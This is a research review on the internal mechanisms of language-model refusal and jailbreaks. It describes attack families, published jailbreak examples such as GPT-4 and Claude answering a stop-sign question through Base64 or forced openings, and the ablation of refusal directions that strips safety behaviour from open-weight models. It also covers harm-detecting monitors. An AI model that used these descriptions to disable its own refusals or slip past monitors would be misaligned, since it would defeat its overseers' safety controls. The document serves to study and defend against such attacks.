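# Do jailbroken outputs take different internal routes than ordinary compliance and refusal?

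## What would count as a different internal route?

A jailbreak is an input, or a change to a model, that makes a language model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to help with most requests and decline some. Soon after ChatGPT came out, people were sharing ways around the refusals on social media. Jailbreaks remain a problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and 11.08% of the answers were unsafe. When they applied known attacks to the same requests, 18.65% were unsafe.

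In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 what tools they would need to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 refused, but it answered when they added an instruction about how the reply had to begin. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 also refused the plain question, then answered when they wrote it in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits.

From the outside, an attacked answer of this kind looks like any other helpful answer. Internally, the model may have handled the request about the stop sign as it would a question about putting up a shelf, or it may have registered that the request was harmful and answered anyway. In the second case, a monitor that reads the model's internal states could detect that the model had registered the harm.

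A different prompt produces different numbers in every layer, so the internal route always differs in a trivial sense. A useful standard requires that jailbroken compliance differ internally from both ordinary refusal and ordinary compliance (answering a harmless request with no attack present). The difference should not merely reflect the wording of the attack, and changing that difference inside the model should change what the model does.

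Attacks themselves come in many kinds. Giarrusso, Suriani and Nardi (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, list 50 strategies in seven families, while Maple and colleagues use four families that divide into seventeen mechanisms. Six groups are enough to follow the research on model internals:

- Suffixes: an automated search produces a string of tokens, and the attacker appends it to the request.
- Roleplay: the prompt gives the model a persona and a scenario, with the harmful request still in plain view.
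- Rewriting: the attacker rewords the request so that it reads as something milder, for instance as a question about the past.
- Encoding: the request arrives in a cipher, an unusual notation or a piece of program code.
- Forced openings: the attacker makes the answer start with words of agreement, either by asking for them or by writing them directly into the model's turn.
- Changed weights: the attacker retrains or edits the model and then asks plainly.

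### From prompt to answer

A chat model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions, where x is the vector of one token:

x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

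x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel to move information from earlier tokens into the vector at a later one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add to the vector instead of replacing it, and this running total, which every layer reads and updates, is called the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

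Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) points out that an opening written into the model's own turn therefore leaves the request's hidden states identical, bit for bit. The architecture guarantees that the harm signal at the request will be intact, so finding it there is not evidence about how the attack works. A roleplay scenario placed before the request can change the request's hidden states, while a suffix placed after it can change only later ones, including those at the start of the answer.

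Software wraps each request in a chat template, which adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn and a few tokens after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. The tokens after the request are the answer-start tokens. They have no content of their own, but researchers study them because the model processes them after the whole request and generates the first word of its answer from the last one. They also affect behaviour. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that removing them made models refuse harmful requests much less often.

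Papers can measure at the request tokens, the answer-start tokens, or the tokens of the answer as the model writes it, but they differ in which tokens they use and how they average them. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) averages over all the request tokens and, separately, over all the answer-start tokens. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last request token and the average of the first 32 answer tokens. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth-last in Llama-3.1-8B. Two studies can both report "harmfulness at the request" but measure somewhat different quantities, so small numerical disagreements between them deserve little weight.

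### Reading hidden states

The commonest tool is the difference of means. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the hidden states of each set at a given token position and layer, and subtracted:

r = (mean hidden state, harmful) − (mean hidden state, harmless)

The result, r, is a direction, meaning a vector along which the two sets differ on average. Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector u. For a new prompt with hidden state h, the projection u·h measures how far the prompt lies along that direction. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of h, so it compares only where the two vectors point. The later argument depends on whether two such directions, a refusal direction and a harmfulness direction, are really distinct.

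A probe does the same job. It is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as "this request is harmful", from hidden states. Researchers usually grade it by AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

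A high AUC is easy to overinterpret. Kwon's probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.996 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its average score was 0.97 on harmful prompts phrased like its training data, but only 0.49 on unsafe prompts from a differently worded set. It still ranked those unsafe prompts above harmless ones that merely sound dangerous (AUC 0.79), so it had learned something about harm as well as one benchmark's phrasing.

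Projections can mislead in a similar way. Kwon measured how far Qwen2.5-1.5B's state at the start of the answer lay along the probe's harm direction. This projection depended on the words at that position. It was 2.80 when the model was about to refuse and 0.22 under a forced opening, a drop that could be mistaken for an attack suppressing a harm signal. When Kwon forced an innocuous, off-topic opening onto the same harmful requests, the projection fell further, to −0.82.

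### Changing hidden states

A reading shows that a pattern accompanies a behaviour. To find out whether the model uses the pattern, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes.

Steering adds a direction u to the hidden states while the model runs, giving h′ = h + αu, where α sets the strength. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction in Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Ablating a direction sets the component along u to zero, giving h′ = h − (u·h)u, and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

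Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another, and it can also be done in both directions, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains. A researcher can copy states from a plain, refused request into the attacked run. If refusal comes back, those states were sufficient to restore it. Copying states from the attacked run into the plain one tests whether the plain run's original states were necessary for refusal. The two tests can disagree. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input could lead to different conclusions.

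Interventions can also mislead, because disrupting an attack can look like restoring the mechanism it bypassed. Kwon replaced the hidden state at the start of an attacked answer with the average state of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-1.5B went from almost never refusing to refusing 100% of the time. But patching in the average state of harmless prompts also raised refusal to 100%, at every layer, so the first result doesn't show that restoring the harm signal restores refusal. Any foreign state at that position disrupted the forced opening, and the model defaulted to refusing.

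A gentler intervention did better than its control on average. Kwon added only the harm direction across the answer positions, which restored refusal on 48% of 100 attacked requests. Random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the harm direction, restored 14% on average, so a good part of the effect came from adding any vector of that length and the rest from the harm direction itself. But results for the 24 random vectors ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one did better than the harm direction. With that much variation, comparing a direction with a single random vector shows very little.

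Another check is whether the model still answers harmless requests normally after the intervention. Chowdhury and colleagues steered models away from the internal change that a roleplay scenario causes, and the models refused more attacked requests. But the same edits raised refusal of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma-2-9B. An edit that makes a model refuse nearly everything influences refusal, but it has not undone what the attack did. Steering aimed at something other than refusal may also affect safety behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tests how much by steering models towards traits with no explicit tie to refusal, such as openness.

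### Which answers to compare

The obvious comparison is between harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless requests that it answers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* that these groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so a gap between their hidden states could encode either property or a mixture.

To separate harm from refusal, a researcher needs harmless requests that get refused and harmful requests that get answered without an attack. XSTest is a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process", and Kwon found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of such questions, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless ones. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model with weak safety training, refused only 63% of plain harmful prompts in Kwon's tests. Comparing these two groups with ordinary refusals and ordinary answers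 lets a researcher vary harm while holding refusal fixed, or vice versa. The harmful requests that a model answers under attack are the fifth group, and the one this report is about.

That fifth group has a confound, because every prompt in it contains an attack. A classifier that tells jailbroken compliance from ordinary compliance may have learned only to recognise roleplay. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one matched in topic and form, and put both into the same roleplay text, so that subtracting one from the other removes much of the text's contribution. They also split the harmful requests by whether the roleplay reversed the refusal. Attacked requests that the model still refuses are a very informative comparison, since the attack is present and only the outcome differs. However, they are scarce, and there are none when an attack works on every request.

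All of this depends on being able to tell which answers count as compliance. The simplest method searches the text for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used it but added a second classifier, because an answer without an apology can still be incoherent or harmless. Wei and colleagues kept an "unclear" class for replies that miss the point, such as bath-bomb instructions in reply to a question about bombs.

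Many answers to jailbreak attempts are neither outright refusals nor successful jailbreaks. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used a set of 330 attacked answers from GPT-4o mini that excludes outright refusals, and human labelers judged only 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. Automated graders disagree about which answers comply. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same instructions and the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. One labeled 1.0% of them compliant and another 24.8%. Much of the gap came from smaller graders that labeled harmful content as evasion when it appeared in a story or a historical account. The error therefore affects fiction and past-tense rewriting attacks the most.

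Some answers are willing but useless. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that attacks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes an extreme version in Llama and Qwen models that researchers had retrained by reinforcement learning to comply. These models acted as if they could fulfil requests whether or not they were able to, and readily made up information about things that do not exist. Other answers are mixed, since a model can condemn an act and still explain how to do it. Maple and colleagues therefore score separately whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out.

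The internal measurements depend on these labels. If half of the "complied" group consists of vague stories, its average hidden state lies between storytelling and instruction, and a probe trained on it may learn to detect fiction. Kwon's set is cleaner than most in this respect, because 94% of the non-refusals under the forced opening were coherent harmful content.

### Three accounts of what goes wrong

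If the labels are good and an attack has worked, one possibility is that the model no longer represents the request as harmful. An encoded request might never produce the internal pattern that the same request produces in plain text. This fits a suggestion by Wei and colleagues that some attacks succeed because ordinary training covers forms of text, such as Base64, that safety training does not.

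Alternatively, the model detects the harm but does not start a refusal, because the mechanism that normally carries the signal from the request to the answer-start tokens fails. Chowdhury and colleagues call this mechanism the "safety relay" and propose that roleplay weakens it.

In the remaining account, a refusal signal does arise but fails to produce a refusal. It may be outweighed by a stronger tendency to continue the text. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) found attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat whose removal made attacks succeed more often and others whose removal made them succeed less often, which is roughly what we would expect if two tendencies were competing. Or the signal may arise too late, once the model is already committed to an answer.

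An example with invented numbers shows how to tell these accounts apart. It treats a hidden state as just two numbers, harmfulness and refusal, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A harmful request that the model refuses is at (8, 8), and a harmless request that it answers is at (1, 1). A harmless request that it wrongly refuses is at (1, 8), and a harmful request that it answers without any attack is at (8, 1).

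The difference of means between the first two groups is (7, 7), a diagonal with unit vector (0.71, 0.71). Ordinary refusals project onto it at about 11.3 and ordinary answers at about 1.4. The harmful request that the model answered and the harmless request that it refused both project at 6.4, exactly halfway between, so this direction can't distinguish these opposite cases. Subtracting each of them from the ordinary refusals at (8, 8) separates harmfulness from refusal. Subtracting the refused harmless request, (1, 8), leaves (7, 0), which is only harmfulness, and subtracting the answered harmful request, (8, 1), leaves (0, 7), which is only refusal.

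With two separate directions, the accounts predict different things for a successful attack. The coordinates in this table are invented too:

| Account | At the answer-start tokens | Some way into the answer | What should bring refusal back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not registered | (1, 1) | (1, 1), or more harmfulness if the model recognises what it is writing | Adding harmfulness, if refusal normally follows from it |
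| Harm registered, no refusal started | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | Adding refusal; extra harmfulness should do little |
| Refusal arises but is overridden | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | Weakening whatever outweighs it |
| Refusal comes too late | (8, 1) | (8, 8) | Adding refusal before the answer gets going |

If the model doesn't register the harm, it would process the attacked request as it does a harmless question from the answer-start tokens onwards, and a monitor reading these two directions there would not detect the attack. If a refusal is overridden, the state before the answer begins looks like that of a model about to refuse. No measurement on the prompt can distinguish a refusal that never starts from one that comes too late, because the two look identical until the model has written some of the answer.

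In the example, the point (8, 1) represents harmful requests that a model answers with no attack. A pattern found there would distinguish jailbroken compliance from ordinary compliance and from refusal, so it would meet the first part of the standard. But a detector based on that pattern might be detecting harmful answering in general, which may have little to do with attacks.

No single account has to cover every family of attack, and early measurements suggest that none does. Chua and colleagues measured where three attacks fall on this plane in Llama-3.1-8B. A persona attack kept the harmfulness signal but lost the refusal signal, while an attack that used program code lost both. A rewriting attack produced a pattern that no row of the table predicts, in which the harmfulness signal fell and the model answered even though the refusal signal was active before the answer began.

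## How does a model refuse an ordinary harmful request?

Most work on how models refuse harmful requests starts from Arditi and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in the residual stream. If refusal depended only on this direction, a jailbreak would have to keep it out of the hidden states or overpower it. Later studies have found more than one such direction. They have also begun to separate the model's recognition of harm from its refusal, which the original direction may combine.

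### A single direction

The difference of means varies by layer and token, so Arditi and colleagues computed one for each answer-start token at each layer. A model with 32 layers and five answer-start tokens yields 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little change to the model's other behaviour. This selection justifies the name "refusal direction", because the subtraction alone doesn't separate refusal from harmfulness.

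The researchers removed the direction by ablating it at every layer and every token, so the model could never represent it. They added it by using the difference of means at its full length, at every token but only in the layer it came from.

The experiments covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B, for instance, wrote a made-up exposé of a president's heroin habit that it had previously refused to write. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

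This ablation is mathematically equivalent to an edit to the weights. Arditi and colleagues tested models edited this way on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of them harmfully, up from 7.0% before the edit, and Qwen 72B answered 78.0%, up from 8.5%. Llama-2 has a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation and contains safety guidelines. The edited 70B model answered only 4.4% of the requests harmfully with this prompt, but 62.9% without it. Further tests suggested that the prompt's content doesn't fully explain the gap. When the prompt was present, something other than the removed direction was still preventing most harmful answers, which a single-direction account doesn't easily explain.

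### More directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for any direction that met two conditions, instead of taking a difference of means. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They ran the search on Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

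Removing the directions they found had smaller side effects. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered its score to 63.3, while removing theirs lowered it only to 67.9. So the difference-of-means direction seems to encode something besides refusal.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. The regions are cones, meaning all the combinations

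λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another. With two b's, this is the quarter-plane between two perpendicular arrows. Every model they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions. The higher-dimensional cones were less reliable, since more of the directions sampled from them had little effect when removed. Larger Qwen2.5 models coped with more dimensions than smaller ones, possibly because their hidden states are longer (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B).

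Finding five perpendicular directions doesn't establish five mechanisms. Removing one leaves the projections onto the others unchanged at that point, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to what remains, which can change those projections. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the difference of means, the difference-of-means direction also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the other unchanged at every layer.

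Several directions passed, or came close enough for practical purposes, and removing any of them still stopped more refusals than removing a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means. The directions seem to contribute separately to a total that has to be high enough for the model to refuse. If they were backups for one another, removing only one should have changed little.

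It's less clear that these directions are separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained them all towards the same target answers, which they generated with the help of the difference-of-means direction. A search through thousands of dimensions could also find vectors that disrupt refusal but that the model doesn't normally use. They partly address this second concern by finding suffixes that weakened one of the independent directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, which suggests that text alone can at least affect that direction.

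Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests that leave out necessary information and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

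Yet when Joad and colleagues added these directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat, they all had very similar effects on the refusal rate. Each made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with roughly the same trade-off. The choice of direction mainly affected the form of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

Removal was more selective. Joad and colleagues had built their test sets so that the unmodified model refused exactly half of the requests. When they removed the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety groups, a small change at most. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types suppressed refusal much more broadly.

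The one-direction claim still holds as a claim about control. In many open-weight models, one direction is enough to turn off most refusals of harmful requests and to turn on refusals of harmless ones. Other directions can also do this, and the safety direction has much less influence over refusals made for other reasons. The direction also doesn't correspond to a single component. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced which attention heads contribute to refusal in OLMo-3-7B. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific effect and the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. A single direction can still summarise what all these components add to the residual stream.

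Researchers still use the refusal direction as a tool. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026, computes it by subtracting activations on prompts the model answers from activations on prompts it refuses, then checks by steering and ablation that it behaves as expected. Arditi and colleagues themselves used the direction to show that adversarial suffixes stop the refusal signal from spreading across tokens.

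### Harm features feed refusal features

Ablation can stop a refusal in more than one way. In the invented example from the previous section, a harmful request that the model refuses sits at (8, 8), where the first coordinate is harmfulness and the second is refusal. Removing the diagonal direction moves it to (0, 0), which erases both. Removing only the refusal coordinate moves it to (8, 0). The model would stop refusing in either case, so a successful ablation doesn't show whether the direction represented harmfulness, refusal or both.

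Sparse autoencoders offer a finer breakdown. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder as a neural network that learns to reconstruct a model's hidden states while keeping most of its own units inactive for any given input. Each unit corresponds to a direction, called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as words about violence.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they looked for the features with the greatest influence on refusal. They treated the features that appeared in all seven categories (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and those specific to some categories as harm features. Suppressing the refusal features stopped refusals much more effectively than suppressing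 the harm features, even within the categories the harm features came from.

To test whether the harm features influence the refusal features, they then pushed the harm features strongly negative and measured the refusal features at the chat-template tokens after the request, where the refusal features are most active. Their activity fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random sets of 100 times as many features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", dropped by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

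This is good evidence that the model first detects something about the harm, which then leads to refusal. It is weaker evidence about what the "harm" features represent. Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories they appeared in, so some may represent a topic, such as drugs, rather than harmfulness. They also started with features that already pointed close to the refusal direction, which would exclude any harm feature that points elsewhere.

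Refusal may also depend on only part of the moral information in a model. Reblitz-Richardson patched moral information between matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B, using progressively more moral directions. With 16 directions, the patch reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgements but only 24% of the effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the extra moral information seems to have added nothing. The result comes from 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for one summary measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The pattern also didn't hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement.

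### Harmfulness at the request, refusal at the answer start

In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models at the last request token and the last answer-start token. The model has the same information available at both tokens because the whole request has been given by then.

The researchers began with plain requests, without attacks. At each token, they located two reference groups: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. The model also made two kinds of mistake, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and they measured which reference group each was closer to.

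At the last request token, harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay near the harmful reference group, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse lay near the harmless one. At the last answer-start token, requests grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, rather than by harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all the models only at the last request token.

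The model appears to detect harm at the end of the request and select refusal over the next few tokens. Zhao and colleagues point out that the states at the start of the answer could show the same grouping if they were still sorted by harmfulness but the model had misclassified some requests. By then, it may have classified a harmful request that it answers as harmless, or a harmless request that it refuses as harmful.

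### The reply inversion test

To settle this, Zhao and colleagues needed an experiment in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request by subtracting the centre of the harmless group from the centre of the harmful group. They took a refusal direction from the start of the answer. Adding either direction to ordinary harmless requests makes the models refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two.

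Their solution was to ask the model about the request. The prompt states what the user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Recognising harm now calls for a word of agreement, while the word that resembles a refusal means that the request is harmless. These are the typical replies that Zhao and colleagues give for the two cases:

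| What the user wants | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

On the bomb question, which is the most informative, adding more of the refusal direction switched the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". In this test, "No" means that making a bomb couldn't cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever they mean in context.

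The harmfulness direction makes models refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" in the other setting, so it can't simply be a push towards agreeing. In both settings, it changes the answer to one that fits a more harmful request. This is causal evidence because Zhao and colleagues changed the hidden states and kept the text the same, so differences in wording can't explain the change in the answers.

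A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't refusing, since a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question. They replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction triggers words that mean refusal, which may be shallower than a decision to decline. They expected that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", steering would produce a mix of replies that decline and replies that say something like "No". This narrows their claim about refusal but doesn't affect the evidence that the two directions do different things.

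A bigger concern is that a replication supports a causal harmfulness direction in only one model. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the test, adding the direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a rerun that compared it with random directions of matched strength. In that rerun, the harmfulness direction pushed replies towards "safe".

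### The two signals under attack

Zhao and colleagues applied the same two measurements to jailbreak prompts that used suffixes, persuasion or fixed templates. At the answer start, the attacked requests generally lay on the side of requests that the model answers. At the last request token, some of them still lay firmly on the harmful side. In those cases the model represented the request as harmful but did not refuse, as at the point (8, 1) in the invented example. This held for only some jailbreaks, so others may work by making the model represent the request as harmless.

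The features that Yeo and colleagues identified show how much this can vary between models, even for a single attack family. They had GPT-4o turn harmful requests that had been reworded to look innocent back into plain ones, and kept the cases in which the tested model refused the plain version. When the rewording worked, the refusal features were 73% weaker than for the plain request in Gemma-2-2B and 40% weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. When it failed, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. Since the failed attempts were reworded too, rewording alone doesn't account for the larger drop.

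In successful attacks, the harm features weakened by 49% in Gemma-2-2B but by only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. So rewriting appears to keep Gemma from detecting much of the harm, while Llama still detects most of it and answers anyway. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a result closer to Llama's for attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where harmfulness at the request stayed easier to separate than refusal at the start of the answer.

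If the harm signal survives an attack, a monitor can use it. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its hidden state at the last request token is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, on attacks that had succeeded. For persuasion attacks on Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, while Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. They describe Latent Guard as comparable to or better than Llama Guard across the attack types they tested.

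All the persuasion prompts were harmful, so the 75% detection rate doesn't measure false alarms. Zhao and colleagues tested harmless requests separately and report that Latent Guard was particularly good at recognising those the model had wrongly refused. By Latent Guard's measure, the other 25% of the successful persuasion prompts looked harmless at the token where the harm signal should be clearest.

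Chua and colleagues treated the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions as a problem to fix. Their training method, HARC, couples the two directions in both prompts and answers.

### How closely does refusal follow harm?

If the two signals are separate, a model might recognise harm without refusing even when nobody attacks it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, argue that this gap is what jailbreaks exploit. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and obtained their directions by switching off the attention heads that refusal depends on most:

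recognition = (harmful, heads off) − (harmless, heads off)

execution = [(harmful, heads on) − (harmful, heads off)] − [(harmless, heads on) − (harmless, heads off)]

The first line compares harmful and harmless requests when the model can't refuse, so the difference should reflect harm but not refusal. In the second line, the first bracket is the heads' contribution to a harmful request, and subtracting the other bracket removes whatever they contribute to every request. Wu and colleagues fitted probes to these contrasts instead of using the plain differences.

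The two directions were nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers, their similarity approached that of random vectors. Wu and colleagues interpret this as recognition becoming separate from refusal as the computation proceeds. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can still affect each other through later layers, so the steering results are stronger evidence than the cosine similarities.

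The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about an effective way to silence someone, which could mean asking a person to speak more quietly. They added the recognition direction and checked how often the model interpreted the prompt as harmful, and what it then did. In a separate test, they added the execution direction to 100 harmless requests from each of two datasets. The models had not refused any of these requests before.

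| Model | Ambiguous prompts read as harmful (recognition added) | Share of those refused | Harmless requests refused (execution added) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% and 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% and 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% and 28% |

In Mistral and Qwen, inducing harm recognition nearly always caused refusal. This is hard to reconcile with a general gap between recognizing harm and refusing, and it fits the finding by Yeo and colleagues that harm features drive refusal features. However, the execution direction had a weak effect in these two models, so the method may have left part of what controls refusal in the recognition direction.

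Llama is the main example of a model that detects a harmful meaning without refusing. When it interpreted a prompt in a harmful sense, it usually wrote something dark and attached a warning. However, half of the ambiguous prompts asked for descriptions or stories, and a model need not refuse to write a grim story. In the examples Wu and colleagues print, Llama answered story prompts with dark stories but refused the prompts that asked for instructions. Its low refusal rate may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as much as any internal gap between detecting harm and refusing.

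Wu and colleagues also strengthened the recognition direction while the refusal heads were off. The answers became more toxic, and the refusal rate stayed at 0%. This supports the idea that recognition produces refusal through those heads. It can't show that recognition and refusal are independent in an intact model, because the heads that would connect them were off.

### Could alarming words exaggerate the separation?

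The case for separating harmfulness from refusal relies heavily on harmless requests that models refuse. These requests are unusual because models tend to refuse them for containing words such as "kill". A refusal direction computed from them may partly represent alarming words, and it would then differ from the harmfulness direction for a reason that has little to do with how models refuse harmful requests.

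In Kwon's work, a test that varied harm and wording independently showed that refusal mainly followed harm. A cosine similarity of about 0.1 between harm and refusal had earlier suggested that the two were separate, but the test showed that over-refusals had inflated the gap.

Refusals of harmful requests also depend partly on vocabulary. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on harmful requests they had refused, this time with an alarming word replaced. The change removed 15.7% of explicit refusals in the 0.8B model, 19.5% in the 2B model and 7.6% in the 27B model. The three largest models depended on vocabulary less than the two smallest. The share of harmful answers rose by no more than 2.6 percentage points at any size, so most of the lost refusals didn't become harmful answers.

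This suggests another explanation for the groups that Zhao and colleagues found at the answer start. Harmful requests that a model answers may tend to be calmly worded, and harmless requests that it refuses tend to sound alarming. Grouping by wording would then look like grouping by refusal. This explanation fails at the last request token, where harmless requests that the model refused lay near the other harmless ones. If alarming words had determined the grouping there, those requests should have been near the harmful ones.

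The reply inversion test also counts against this objection. If the refusal direction stood for alarming words, steering with it should, if anything, make the model more likely to say that a bomb could cause harm, but it made the model answer "No". So the objection weakens the evidence from grouping more than the evidence from steering, although the steering result has been only partially replicated.

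Cosine similarities between harm and refusal directions deserve the least weight. Zhao and colleagues report a similarity of around 0.1 in Llama 2, but they took the two directions from different tokens, and even a single property might have different directions at different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson found three very different similarities in one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The similarity was 0.977 when both directions came from the request token, where they were defined using overlapping sets of prompts. It was 0.49 within the model's written reasoning, and 0.16 between harm at the request and refusal further downstream.

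A more direct test is to remove refusal and check what else gets worse. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgements only fell from 75% to 73%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same ablation lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60.4%, while ablating random directions left it at about 74.7%. Moral judgement isn't the same as recognising a harmful request, but the two are close enough for these results to suggest that refusal is less separable from harm recognition in Llama-3.1-8B than in OLMo-3-7B. An attack that suppresses refusal in Llama-3.1-8B might therefore also impair some of the model's judgement.

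## How do adversarial suffixes prevent the refusal?

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually gibberish to humans, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request to get the model to answer it. Researchers mostly study suffixes generated by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used automated method.

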